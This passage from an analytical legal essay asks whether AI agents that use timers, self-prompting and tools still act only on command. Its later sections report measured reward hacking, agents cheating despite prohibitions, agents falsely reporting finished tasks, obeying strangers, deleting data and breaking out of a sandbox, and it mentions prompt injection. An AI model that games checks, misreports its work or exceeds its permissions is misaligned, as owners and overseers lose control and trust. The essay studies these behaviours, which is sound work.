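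A robotaxi that can complete every trip alone is therefore fully automated but not autonomous, unless it can also decide to stop carrying passengers and deliver parcels instead. This requirement is close to SAE's idea of self-governance. The standard uses the word "external" rather than "human", so a system under the effective oversight of another program would not qualify as autonomous, even if no person was monitoring either of them.

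It is less clear what counts as changing a goal. A robotaxi that finds a bridge closed adopts the new aim of reaching the next bridge, but only to get to its original destination. If such intermediate aims counted, a satellite navigation device would partly qualify as autonomous, so the standard presumably refers to the system's overall purpose. That purpose is easy to identify for a taxi, but harder for a system told to "improve the business", where nearly anything could be an intermediate aim.

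One imaginary delivery van can show how far these definitions diverge. A dispatcher loads the driverless van with parcels and a list of addresses and phone numbers, then presses "start". The van chooses its own route, lane and speed, and nobody watches the road. When it arrives, it automatically phones the customer to come out. The van isn't a weapon, so the table applies Directive 3000.09 by analogy, with delivery addresses in place of targets.

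| Definition | What matters | Result for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention, as in *Glasser* | Whether a person initiates each call | Dials automatically |
| *Duguid* | Whether the equipment can use a random or sequential number generator | Not an autodialer |
| SAE J3016 (2021) | Whether the system governs itself or obeys users' commands | Not autonomous |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Whether a person controls the motion or monitors in order to intervene immediately | Travels autonomously |
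| Directive 3000.09, by analogy | Whether a person selected the targets | Semi-autonomous |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Whether the system can change its own goal or domain of use | Automated, not autonomous |

Small changes in staffing would alter some of these results without making the van any more or less capable. If an employee at the depot clicked a button to place each call, the van would no longer dial automatically under *Glasser*. If another employee watched the road through the van's cameras with a hand on a remote brake, the van would no longer travel autonomously under the wording of the UK Act. The second employee would make no difference under the Directive, but the result there would change if the dispatcher stopped supplying addresses and let the van decide which customers to serve. Even then, the van would not be autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989 unless it could give up delivering parcels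 for some other purpose.

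## What an AI agent does between instructions

The delivery van worked through a list of addresses from a dispatcher, but an AI agent often writes its own list of tasks. How this affects the activation, content and supervision conditions depends on how agents work, which is simpler than the word "agent" suggests.

### The agent loop

At the center of an agent is a language model, which takes in text and returns text. It does this only when another program calls it, and between calls it does nothing. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent platforms, recall that early applications stopped there. A user typed a prompt and got text back, and the model had no memory and no means of acting on anything. An agent surrounds the model with ordinary software that repeats a cycle:

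1. The software assembles a text containing the user's goal, any saved notes and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or an email account.
2. It sends this text to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as searching a store for letter-size paper.
4. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
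5. It calls the model again with the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call, or until the software reaches a limit, for example on time.

This cycle of tool calls and results is called the agent loop. In the loop that Perplexity's Assistant ran, the tool calls were replies from Perplexity's servers and the results were screenshots. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, first made the idea widely known. It repeatedly prompted a model to plan and carry out steps toward a goal the user had typed in.

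Li and colleagues define an autonomous agent as one that keeps information between interactions, plans several steps ahead, uses tools, and has enough autonomy to act "without per-step human approval". The last feature makes a gap in supervision part of the definition.

The loop also complicates CONTU's description of the computer as an inert instrument. The model fits that description because it runs only when something calls it. But the software around it can keep calling it for hours, so the system as a whole isn't inert. A provider could truthfully tell a court that its model has never done anything without a prompt, but this would be misleading if the provider's own software had assembled nearly all of the prompts.

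### Instructions that nobody typed

A model retains nothing from earlier calls, so an agent's memory is text that the software saves and adds to the model's input in later calls. OpenAI's dot, a personal agent launched in September 2026, is one example. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it has its own computer, starts with what ChatGPT has already saved about the user, and learns how the user likes to work. The same request can lead to different actions in March and in June because the saved text has changed.

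OpenClaw shows in more detail how saved text can become instructions. It is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and people usually control it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw's documentation describes a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some account types. Each time, the software sends the model a fixed text with instructions to read a checklist file if one exists, follow it strictly, not revive old tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a set acknowledgment if nothing needs attention.

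OpenClaw sends the heartbeat prompt "verbatim as the user message". Models receive text labeled by source, and the heartbeat has the same label as something the user typed. A day's record can therefore contain 48 messages marked as the user's that the user never wrote. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, part of the documentation for the Hermes agent, says that agent's recurring prompt also "fires as a normal user turn", though in Hermes the user writes the prompt. Anyone who relies on such a log in court to show what a user asked for would have to find out who wrote each message.

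An agent sometimes writes the instructions that it, or another agent it starts, acts on next. This is called self-prompting. OpenClaw's checklist, for example, is an ordinary file that the agent can rewrite if the user asks. The documentation also suggests a line that users can add to the heartbeat text, telling the agent to replace the checklist with a better one if it becomes stale. After a few weeks, the agent may be strictly following a checklist that is mostly its own work. It still acts only as instructed, so it appears command-dependent. But the content condition was supposed to connect the machine's conduct to a person's choices, and that connection is much weaker when the agent wrote most of the instructions.

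OpenClaw skips the wake-up if the checklist file is blank, but if the file is missing, the wake-up goes ahead and "the model decides what to do". A user who deletes the checklist to stop the agent therefore gives it more discretion than a user who only empties it. The fixed text still includes an instruction to do nothing if nothing needs attention, and users can switch the heartbeat off. Even so, the model has far more discretion than a program whose instructions determine its output.

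### Starting without a request

Timers are the simplest way to start an agent without a new request. ChatGPT added them in January 2025 with a feature called Tasks. A user can ask, for example, for a summary of the day's financial news when the market closes (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, scheduled tasks can now also search the web and connected apps and send an alert only when something has changed. Each check still starts on a schedule, however. CMOtech US reports that the tasks don't support webhooks, which are signals one online service sends another when something happens.

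Other agents react to events, such as an incoming message or a change in a database. This strains the activation condition more than a timer does, because an outsider may determine when the agent starts, whereas the user or developer sets a timer in advance. Someone who sends an email can activate an agent that monitors the inbox, and because the model then reads the email, the sender also supplies some of the text the agent acts on. Li and colleagues warn that a malicious instruction hidden in such text can cause an agent to leak private data or install software, an attack known as prompt injection.

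Providers therefore have to specify whose words count as an instruction. xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the documentation for a competing agent, says that an automatic check reviews each action before the Bot takes it. The check considers what the user asked for, and text from an email or a web page "doesn't count as your request". CONTU had no reason to consider such a rule, because in 1978 it was usually obvious who was directing a computer.

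An agent can also start another agent. Li and colleagues mention frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI, which let several agents converse or divide up roles. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a review written days after the launch, Voorhees describes moving large projects into separate threads of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and leaving the dot to manage them. xAI lists "a message from another Bot" among the ways work can start without the user. The second agent is command-dependent in one sense, since it waits for an instruction and then acts on it, but no person gave that instruction. The activation condition holds only if "indirectly", which CONTU did not define, covers a chain that runs from a person through the first agent's choice to delegate.

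OpenAI presents the ability to start work without a request as the main attraction of dots. In 2025, VentureBeat reported Fidji Simo, then in charge of the company's applications, as saying that the real breakthrough would be assistants that help people reach their goals "without waiting for you to prompt them". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes a dot that finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

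The user in this example never mentioned the television. They set up the dot and gave it access to their purchases, so a person started the system only in the loosest sense, and nobody told it to look for a refund. The supervision condition still holds because the dot waits for approval before it contacts the store. The refund request looks like the user's own act mainly because they approved it.

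### Thirty days of printer paper

A user's single instruction can also cover many later actions. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Keep printer paper in stock, at most $200 a month" (all figures here are illustrative). The agent writes a checklist and sets a timer that runs it once a day for the next 30 days. Each day it makes about 12 model calls for tasks such as reading its notes, getting the page count from the printer, estimating how much paper is left and checking prices. The user directly starts none of the month's roughly 360 calls, because the timer starts 30 of them and the software starts the rest by returning a result to the model.

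On days 4 and 12 the paper is running low, and the agent orders a $60 box from the usual seller. On day 20 the usual seller has run out. The agent writes itself a new instruction to find another seller with paper in stock at the lowest price per box. It finds one that charges $68 for a single box, or $60 with a monthly subscription that runs for at least a year. The agent opens an account in the user's name, accepts the terms and subscribes.

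The month's spending comes to $180, which is within the limit. The subscription, however, adds up to $720 over the year.

| Step | Activation | Content | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes the instruction | Holds | Holds for the product and the limit | Holds |
| The timer wakes the agent each day | No clear answer | Mostly holds | Fails |
| The agent orders from the usual seller (days 4 and 12) | No clear answer | Mostly holds | Fails unless the user must approve |
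| The agent opens an account with a new seller (day 20) | No clear answer | Fails | Fails unless the user must approve |
| The agent accepts the subscription (day 20) | No clear answer | Fails | Fails unless the user must approve |

The activation condition gives no clear answer because the user's sentence led to the timer. A person started all 360 calls if that sentence counts as starting the system indirectly, but none of them if a person has to start each piece of work. Under either interpretation, the result is the same for reading the printer's page count and for accepting a yearlong subscription, so the condition can't help a court identify the step that caused the trouble.

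The content condition does separate the steps. In the early orders, the agent chooses the day and the quantity, but most people would still call this doing what the user asked. On day 20 the agent could have waited for the usual seller to restock, asked the user, bought a single box for $68, or subscribed. All four options fit the spending limit (a single box would have brought the month's total to $188), and the user's instruction didn't specify which to take. The agent chose by looking for the lowest price per box, an aim that came from its own note. The user had set a spending limit but hadn't asked for the cheapest box.

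None of this proves that the agent exceeded its authority. An instruction can permit a step without specifying it, as when the assistant in Desai and Riedl's example picks a $150 courier. Whether the first instruction covers everything the agent does in response is a separate legal question.

### What counts as supervision

The supervision condition depends largely on the product and its settings. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a dot needs the user's approval to buy something through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. xAI advises users to set explicit boundaries for purchases and for accepting legal terms, which would cover both of the agent's questionable steps on day 20. But a Grok Bot takes most of its actions without asking the user.

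Requiring the user's approval gives only partial protection. If work started without the user, xAI's approval request expires after about ten minutes. A request that appears at 3 a.m. will usually expire before anyone sees it, so the office presumably runs short of paper but avoids the subscription. The user can also choose "Always allow", which can save a rule for matching actions. Suppose the user did this on day 4 for a $60 box of paper. When another $60 charge for a box of paper comes up on day 20, the software has to determine whether it matches the rule. The user's approval of one purchase now serves as a second standing instruction and has the same problem as the first.

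The value of an approval also depends on what the user sees. xAI's approval card shows the proposed operation and its inputs. If a card showed only "printer paper, $60" and the year's commitment appeared only in the seller's terms, the user would approve the purchase without knowing its most important term. The user's click would then resemble the clicks of Hilton's employees, who started every call but decided very little about it.

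A more generous reading of the supervision condition, on which it is met whenever a person can step in, seems too easy to satisfy. OpenAI tells users that they can pause a dot "at any time", so the condition would hold for all 30 days, even while the user is asleep. But the power to pause is useful only to someone who learns about the subscription before the agent accepts it. OpenAI applied a stricter standard to an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, whose safeguards include a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain websites, though OpenAI's help page doesn't treat this as complete protection.

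OpenClaw's heartbeat is close to the opposite extreme. By default, its wake-ups send no messages to outside apps, and the web chat hides the timer's prompts and the agent's replies that nothing needs attention. The transcript can still contain them, so a lawyer might later reconstruct what happened on day 20. But the condition requires supervision between the instruction and the act.

### The old inventory program

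Comparing the agent with a conventional inventory program helps to show what is new about the agent. Suppose the program's only rule is to order another box from the usual seller when fewer than three remain. Like the agent, it checks the stock every day without being asked, and nobody watches it, so the two have about the same results for activation and supervision. UETA's drafters accepted both features in 1999, when they described the carmaker's ordering system as a tool.

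The two systems differ on day 20. The inventory program sends its order, receives a reply that the item is out of stock, and either waits or reports an error. Eventually someone finds an empty shelf and works out what to do. The program's rigidity is a crude form of supervision, because a person has to deal with any situation its rule doesn't cover. The agent deals with the problem itself, so nobody hears about it. Most users want this from an agent on most days, but in this case it leaves the user with a subscription.

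A programmer could have added a fallback to the old program, such as trying a second seller if the first has run out. With enough fallbacks, the program could even have subscribed. But then a person would have written the rule that led to the subscription, and a court could ask why they wrote it, as the Singapore courts did with Boonen's fallback price. In the agent's case, no person chose to look for the lowest price per box.

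### Length, self-prompting and tools

When people call an agent autonomous, they often mean that it works for a long time, prompts itself and uses tools. Removing these features from the paper-buying agent one at a time shows that they strain different conditions.

A task's length mainly strains supervision, because nobody can watch an agent for a month. The content condition can fail just as badly in a short task as in the 30-day version. Suppose the user asks for a box of paper now, for at most $200, and turns to answer the phone. The usual seller has run out, and the agent writes the same note about the lowest price and subscribes within three minutes. The inventory program, by contrast, could run for ten years without weakening the content condition.

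A longer task also makes the activation condition less informative, because one command has to account for more actions, but the condition can still be met. If a user clicks "start" and the agent works for eight hours, a person has clearly started it. It is harder to say whether a person started a two-minute check that a timer triggers at 3 a.m. The length of the tasks that agents can complete, which researchers now measure, is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent satisfies the activation condition.

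Without self-prompting, the agent would work directly from the user's sentence at each step, with no checklist or notes of its own. The content condition would be closer to being met, but not fully, because the model would still have to choose a tool call when the usual seller ran out and might still pick the subscription. But there would be no intermediate instruction replacing the user's limit with a different aim. Such substitutions can accumulate, because each new instruction may build on the last. If the agent passes one to a second agent, the second agent may never see what the user originally wrote. Self-prompting also affects the activation condition if the agent uses it to set its own timer or start other agents.

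Finally, suppose the agent can recommend a purchase but has no tools to place an order or open an account. On day 20 the user reads that a year's subscription would cost $60 a month, and decides whether to buy it. A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until someone reads it, so the reader supervises the chatbot without setting out to. Because a tool call can take effect before anyone reads it, tool use strains the supervision condition even when the task lasts only two seconds. It need not strain the content condition. If a user asks an assistant to turn off the kitchen light and it does so with a single tool call, the instruction has settled everything that matters.

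A provider can therefore restore supervision of the most expensive step by requiring approval for one tool, such as payments, without shortening the task or preventing the agent from planning. The agent could still instruct itself to find the lowest price per box, but the user could reject the result.

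## How far agents depart from their instructions: measurements and incidents

The paper-buying agent is hypothetical, and its yearlong subscription would annoy most users more than harm them. Much more evidence about how real agents depart from their instructions has appeared since early 2026. These departures have very different implications for command dependence, so it helps to sort them before looking at the measurements.

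- An *unmentioned step* is one that nobody spelled out but the task needed. For example, an agent told to keep paper in stock reads the printer's page count.
- An *unpermitted step* goes beyond the permission the user gave. The agent pays for the paper from another department's account, which it happens to be able to reach.
- A *forbidden step* goes against an explicit instruction. The user set a limit of $200 a month, and the agent spends $230.

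Steps the user didn't mention are weak evidence against command dependence. Someone who asks for a result normally accepts the ordinary means of getting it, so the user's instruction still explains why the agent read the page count. It does not explain why the agent used another department's account. Overspending is the clearest departure, because the user had set a limit and the agent exceeded it. An agent that takes unpermitted or forbidden steps is not acting "only as instructed" in any useful sense.

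Disobeying an instruction doesn't prove that a system governs itself. As a defender of the tool theory can point out, DeMott's faulty fax machine doesn't do what it was told either, and nobody calls it autonomous. But an agent's forbidden step often advances the task, or seems to, as when it gets the paper by overspending, while a jammed fax machine gets no closer to delivering the message. A court could still call the agent a tool, but not on the ground that it does only what people tell it to do.

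### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measurement of AI agents doesn't count departures at all. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need. The estimate has three steps:

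1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the model on each task six times.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

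One way to write the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter and would be a quarter of *h* if *b* were 1.

The estimates are rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which drew on METR's data file in October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modeling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had logged no further update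 by early October, so its figures lag well behind the models people now use.

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure task difficulty, and METR explicitly rejects reading them as hours of independence. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria, so they leave less open than most real work. METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated, which human reviewers then check and may rescore. The horizon is therefore designed to leave out such cheating, the behavior that matters most here, and a model could have a horizon of 100 hours without ever taking a step its user would object to.

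### How closely people watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more relevant to the supervision condition, because it examines how people use agents. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by software that customers built on Anthropic's models. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026.

The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

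Anthropic contrasts these longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, and concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. The comparison adds little support for this conclusion, though it may be right, because the five hours are the time a human would take, and an agent working five times as fast would finish in one. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the figures measure different things. Better evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people's habits were changing too.

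Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

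This is plausible, though interruptions show only that some people were watching some of the time. Nobody knows how often users were watching during the other 91% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Unlike an approval, which comes before the agent acts, an interruption can also come too late to prevent a mistake.

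Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This counts in favor of command dependence, since the agent handed the decision back to a person. But the model decides when to ask, and Anthropic accepts that it may not stop at the right moments. A user who relies on these questions is therefore trusting, in part, the model's judgment, which they are supposed to supervise.

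About 73% of the sampled tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude, which the researchers used to classify the calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

Claude also rated each call's autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. Routine system checks triggered by heartbeat timers scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, so an agent can evidently act with little direction and still pose little risk. The scores are useful for comparing actions, but a court couldn't use them to decide when an agent is no longer just a tool. The researchers also didn't count how often agents exceeded their permission.

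### Cheating

The closest evidence for that comes from tests of *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies an automatic check without properly doing the task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

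| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but chance could explain small differences. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

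Faisal lists several kinds of "cheating" that a lawyer would want to separate: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The task called for deleting files, but it is hard to believe that permission to free space extended to a file in use. A script written to delete the largest file would have done the same damage, but a person would have chosen that rule.

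The scores also can't be read as rates for everyday work, because they come from set scenarios. A low score doesn't satisfy the content condition, since an agent that never cheats may still choose the seller, the quantity and the terms. The scores vary too widely to support a single finding about obedience for all "AI agents". If a provider replaces an agent's model, an agent that followed its instructions last month may not do so this month.

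Measuring whether agents take forbidden steps requires a different kind of test, one with explicit prohibitions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating, another told the models to solve the exercise legitimately, and the strictest listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions. Four models appeared to cheat more when warned, but with only 23 runs per model for each set of instructions, some of that could be chance.

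The warning eliminated roughly three-quarters of the cheating, so the models did respond to their instructions. But the cheating that remained doesn't fit CONTU's description of a computer that can do "only what it is directed to do". The instruction may have been lost in some cases, much as State Farm's computer never received the news of the accident. That can't explain every case, because *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents sometimes disregard such instructions "even while referencing those instructions" in their written reasoning.

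Other agents can also influence how far an agent departs from its instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. This cheating is hard to classify as a departure from instructions, because the agents could have read the instruction to mean that only passing the tests mattered.

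The later results are harder to attribute to the instruction. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% for the rest. A user who started such a network would have given the command, but whether a particular agent cheated would depend largely on which agents it was connected to. A cheat was available in these experiments, so they don't show how common cheating is in commercial systems.

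### Agents that obeyed strangers

Benchmarks give an agent a task and an environment with limited surprises. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead left six OpenClaw agents running for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to cause trouble. The researchers talked to the agents, and some tried to trick or break them. Four agents used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own operating instructions. Each also had an owner, who set it up and controlled it.

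The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources in loops. One agent in a dispute over confidentiality had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed they hadn't. These false reports are a particular problem for supervision because an owner who believes one has no reason to step in.

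Some of the other steps agents took without explicit instructions were harmless, and most owners would be pleased with them. Agents installed missing software or wrote small programs to get past an obstacle, and one spent several hours setting up an email service, comparing providers and correcting its own mistakes.

An agent that obeys a stranger is doing something its owner clearly hasn't permitted. But this is a strange sort of autonomy, since the agent did what someone told it to. The definition of command dependence leaves open whose instructions count. An agent that takes orders from anyone who emails it may be entirely dependent on commands, yet the attribution rule would then assign its actions to the stranger rather than the owner.

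The researchers also found less initiative than they had expected, with people starting most of the agents' actions. An agent could have used its heartbeat or a scheduled task to work through its own list, but the agents very rarely did. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Software bugs explain part of this, since timers often failed to fire. But even after an upgrade on February 10, the researchers didn't see agents work this way unless a person had explicitly asked for it. The same agents that took drastic steps in the middle of a task rarely started one, so the activation condition mostly held even though the content condition was failing.

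Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, and a single example is enough to establish one, so their cases don't show how often agents fail. They also report attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. Both models date from early 2026 and now have stronger successors, so the lack of initiative in particular may not last.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

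Reports from ordinary users are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints from public sources such as Hacker News and GitHub, where programmers report software faults. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, and one complaint can fall into several. The largest category is "overeagerness", with 1,566 reports, and the next largest specific category is destructive actions, with 622. Unauthorized access accounts for 237. About 79% of the reports describe negligible damage or a loss the user could recover, and 3.4% describe severe harm.

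Nobody has verified these reports, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a session that went well. "Overeagerness" is probably the least informative category for a lawyer, because it could include both an agent that tidied a neighboring file and one that rewrote a program its user had told it to leave alone.

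More serious departures have happened during professional testing. In mid-2026, agents in AI laboratories' security tests acted against outside systems without permission. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents also took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation.

An incident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 is closer to everyday use. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials, the codes that let a program use a system, and deleted a storage volume, a section of disk space where a server keeps data. Anyone who assigns such work would expect the agent to look for the cause of a credential problem without being told to, but not to delete a volume. In Anthropic's sample, missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of the times Claude Code stopped to consult its user.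 If the PocketOS agent had stopped to ask, a person would have made the decision.

The deletion went through, so the agent had the necessary technical access. Engineers often call this access "permission", but for command dependence, permission means that someone has agreed to the action. A cleaner with a key to the house can get at the furniture, but the owner hasn't agreed to let the cleaner sell it. If access counted as permission, every action that succeeded would be permitted, and an agent's obedience would depend on how carefully someone had set up its accounts.

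A rule against deleting data without asking would make such a deletion a forbidden step, leaving little to argue about except who should bear the cost. Without a rule, it is less certain how to classify the deletion. A lawyer would have to work out what a company agrees to when it gives an agent a task and broad access without saying what the agent must not do.

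## Does the first instruction cover everything that follows?

The main argument for keeping command dependence as a legal test is that a company accepts whatever follows from a task it gives an agent, because none of it would have happened without its instruction. Defenders of the test can admit that agents write their own checklists, wake on timers and start other agents, and still argue that every chain of actions begins with a person, so the agent remains a tool however long it runs.

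### The argument at its strongest

The reasoning goes like this:

1. A person's instruction started the chain of events that led to each of the agent's actions.
2. Everything the agent does along the way is a means to the goal in that instruction.
3. Something that acts only because a person started it, and only to reach that person's goal, is a tool.
4. So the agent is a tool, whether it takes two actions or two million.

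*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explicitly defends the idea of an unbroken chain from the first human instruction. Software can create, or "spawn", more software without a human asking for it, but Fagan points out that the chain of creation "can always be traced back to humans". Fagan is writing about property, where somebody has to own a spawned agent and pay tax on its income. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that nobody owns such an agent, because the owner of the software that created it never explicitly asked for it. Under the first-instruction argument, the owner did ask for it indirectly.

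The argument has a practical attraction too. If an agent stopped being a tool after enough steps, its user could shed responsibility by giving vaguer instructions and checking on it less often. It is also hard to say where the change would happen, since an agent that is a tool at its tenth step presumably doesn't become something else at the eleventh. (This shows only that any change would be gradual, not that there isn't one.)

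The claim that every step is a means to the user's goal needs more defending, because agents do things their users never wanted. The usual defense is that agents that go wrong are still pursuing the goal they were given. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Ninth Circuit* (2026) applies this defense to security tests by OpenAI and Anthropic that went wrong in mid-2026. In OpenAI's test, an agent found an unknown software flaw, broke out of its sandbox (a closed test environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In some of Anthropic's tests, the prompt told agents that everything around them was simulated, but because of a configuration error it wasn't. Masnick denies that any of these agents went rogue, because they were "doing literally what they were asked to do", which was to reach a goal "by any means necessary".

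This works well for the Anthropic agents, which acted on false information that people had given them, much as State Farm's computer did. OpenAI's agent is a harder case because its developers had tried to confine it, so they evidently wanted the goal but not every possible means of reaching it. Unless the prompt contained something like "by any means necessary", those words are Masnick's addition. Masnick also reports a general view that neither company is likely to have broken the hacking statute, partly because no human decided to break in. If so, the people who supplied the goal did not make the decision that caused the damage, and neither did anyone else.

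The defense also risks becoming impossible to refute, because almost any action serves the user's goal if the goal is broad enough. The yearlong paper subscription kept the office in stock, but stealing paper from the neighbors would have done so too. And the defense doesn't fit the OpenClaw agents that obeyed strangers, because those agents were serving somebody else's goal.

### Causing, permitting and settling

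Saying that an instruction "covers" a later step can mean that it caused the step, permitted it, or determined what it would be. In one of Fagan's examples, a user tells an agent to "plan a birthday party", and the agent develops a theme, draws up a guest list and shops for gifts. The instruction caused all of these steps and probably permitted the shopping, within reason, but it determined almost nothing about who would be on the guest list.

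The first-instruction argument shows only that the instruction caused the step. The judges in *Bockhorst* held State Farm to its computer's output because they thought people's directions had determined what the computer did, which is a stronger claim than causation. Whether a user is bound by an agent's purchase may depend instead on what the user permitted. Showing that an instruction caused a step is therefore not enough to support legal conclusions that were based on determination or permission.

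Vague instructions widen the gap. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, notes that under-specified instructions leave agents more discretion over how to carry out a task, and that an agent can pass a system's evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the work. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, observes that users now delegate "outcomes, not just clicks". Someone who delegates an outcome often accepts the ordinary means of reaching it. But that is a claim about permission, which a court would have to test step by step and could not infer from who started the agent.

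A causal chain can also be very long. Fagan imagines a corporation that creates an algorithm in 2025, and that algorithm creates another a hundred years later. Fagan accepts that this gap in time weakens the idea of human origin, but would still let the corporation, if it exists, own the new algorithm, because society is better off when such things have owners. If the corporation has dissolved and nobody can trace the algorithm to it, Fagan would give ownership to whoever first takes control. The causal chain is unbroken in both cases, so Fagan's rule rests on the benefits of having an owner.

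The argument is also too broad. Someone switches on every machine, so if a human start ruled out autonomy, no weapon could meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous one. A defender could avoid this problem by adopting Fagan's vocabulary, which allows for an "autonomous tool", meaning a useful device that originates with humans and works without oversight. A wild honeybee doesn't meet this definition because humans didn't create it, while a farmed bee is a tool but not an autonomous one because beekeeping takes oversight. But if even a fully independent machine counts as a tool, a court can infer from that label only that an agent originated with humans, not how it behaved.

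### The purchasing manager

Employees also act on instructions, but Fagan explains why companies give their managers discretion. A manager told to buy raw materials at a fixed price would miss the chance to save money when the market fell. One told to buy at the lowest price would have to ignore a supplier's poor quality or bad relations with its workers. Everything a manager with discretion buys still traces back to the employer's instruction and serves the employer's goal, but people don't regard the manager as a tool.

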